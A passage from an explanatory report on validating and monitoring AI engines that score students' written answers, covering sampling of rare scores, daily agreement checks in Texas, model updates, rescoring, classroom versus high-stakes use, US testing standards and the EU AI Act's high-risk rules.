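The same problem affects rare scores. If a tenth of answers deserve full marks, a sample of 150 will contain only about 15 that do. A programme can select more answers at the rare score for this part of the check, then weight the results by how common each score is when calculating overall accuracy. This matters especially for prompted models, because they often misjudge partly correct answers.

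These checks treat the human scores as correct, so they miss any bias the model has learned from human scorers, such as marking down misspelled answers. One way to find that bias is to have experts score the same answers with and without spelling corrections.

### Monitoring and model updates

Agreement between engine and human scores can change after a successful check because the students, human scorers or model change. In Texas, the state's contractors compared the two sets of scores every day during the test, using a random sample of about 10 percent of answers. Only a random sample can be used to judge the engine's overall performance, because the other answers that people score are unusual or uncertain.

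Detecting a small decline in accuracy takes many answers. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing a fall from 85 to 80 percent, a programme needs about 900 randomly chosen answers from before the change and 900 from after it. A large state can collect that many in a day, but a single school can't.

When a model is updated, it is more efficient to have the old and new versions score the same human-scored answers, so that differences between students can't affect the comparison. TIMSS checks human scoring in a similar way. In each round, a country's current scorers rescore 200 answers per question from the previous round, which shows whether scoring has become stricter or more lenient. The programme should compare the two model versions on each task separately, since gains on some tasks can hide losses on others. It also needs new answers, because old ones can't show whether students have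 started writing differently.

Students and schools can find some scoring errors by asking for an answer to be rescored. In Texas, a district can pay to have a person rescore an answer, and the state waives the fee if the score changes. Rescoring can correct an error only if someone suspects it, and few people are likely to challenge a score that is too high.

The Dallas school district requested rescores of thousands of STAAR tests, and about a third received higher scores, according to the Longview News-Journal. This doesn't establish that the automated scoring engine was at fault, because requested rescores aren't a random sample and human scoring also varies. On the two-point reading questions in 2024, two human scorers gave the same score about 76 percent of the time, so some scores would have changed even if a person had given the first one.

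### Classroom feedback and scores with consequences

How closely a model needs to agree with human scorers depends on what happens after a wrong score. A teacher who uses a model to decide what to review tomorrow can read the answers, talk to the students and change the plan. A wrong score on a test that affects promotion or admission may be hard to notice and slow to correct.

Feedback also loses its value if it arrives late. In the first phase of Carbon TIME, people scored the answers, and the results came only after students had finished the course, so teachers couldn't use the detailed information about their students' misconceptions. Scores from a model with a QWK of 0.65 would have been more useful to them during the course than perfect scores after it.

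Random errors matter less when a teacher looks at a whole class. Suppose 18 of 30 students understand that heating makes particles move faster, and a model classifies 85 percent of students correctly, both among those who understand and among those who don't. It will misclassify four or five students, but its count of those who understand will be about 17 (18 × 0.85 + 12 × 0.15), close to the actual 18.

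However, transfer errors are often not random. If the model recognises only half of the correct answers on a new task because students use unfamiliar wording, it may credit only nine students. The teacher would then spend a lesson on something most of the class already understands. Lower agreement is acceptable in the classroom if the teacher can see the answers and the model has no strong tendency to miss one idea. Students who receive automated feedback without a teacher involved have less protection from scoring errors.

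A programme whose scores have consequences needs close agreement on every task and for every group, human review of uncertain answers, and a way to appeal. PISA has different needs because it reports results for countries and large groups, not individual students. Errors that cancel out across thousands of students do little harm there, but a model that scored answers in one language slightly more strictly could change how countries compare.

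### Professional standards and the EU AI Act

The main professional rules in the United States are the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations for education research, psychology and educational measurement published in 2014. Under these standards, developers who score complex answers automatically should document what answers at each score level are like and give the theoretical and empirical basis for the algorithm. There should also be evidence that scores of written answers are valid for relevant groups of students. A high average QWK on old tasks doesn't meet either requirement for a new task.

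The Center for Assessment (2026), a US organisation that advises testing programmes, wants scoring systems in operational use to be deterministic, meaning that the same answer always gets the same score. It also wants developers to validate them against human ratings and run them in secure, locally controlled environments. Many prompted models would not qualify because they run on a provider's servers.

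Making a model's scores more repeatable can reduce their accuracy. In Frohn's experiment, GPT-5.4 Nano reached a kappa of 0.75 with human scorers at a setting that allows random variation, but only 0.56 at the setting that minimises it. The larger GPT-5.4 was about equally accurate at both settings (0.70 and 0.71). A programme should therefore test a model at the settings it will use.

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems for evaluating learning outcomes as high-risk. Their providers will have to manage risks, document how the system works, keep records, allow for human oversight and state how accurate it is. Their data must also suit the setting where the system will be used, which could be a problem for a model trained on one age group and sold for another. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027.

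The Act's definition of high-risk systems includes those whose results steer a student's learning, so a tool that scores practice answers and chooses the next exercise could count as high-risk even if it produces no official results. There are exceptions for systems that pose no significant risk. One of the Act's examples is software that checks a teacher's completed grading for departures from the teacher's usual pattern, which is similar to how TIMSS used its models in 2023.
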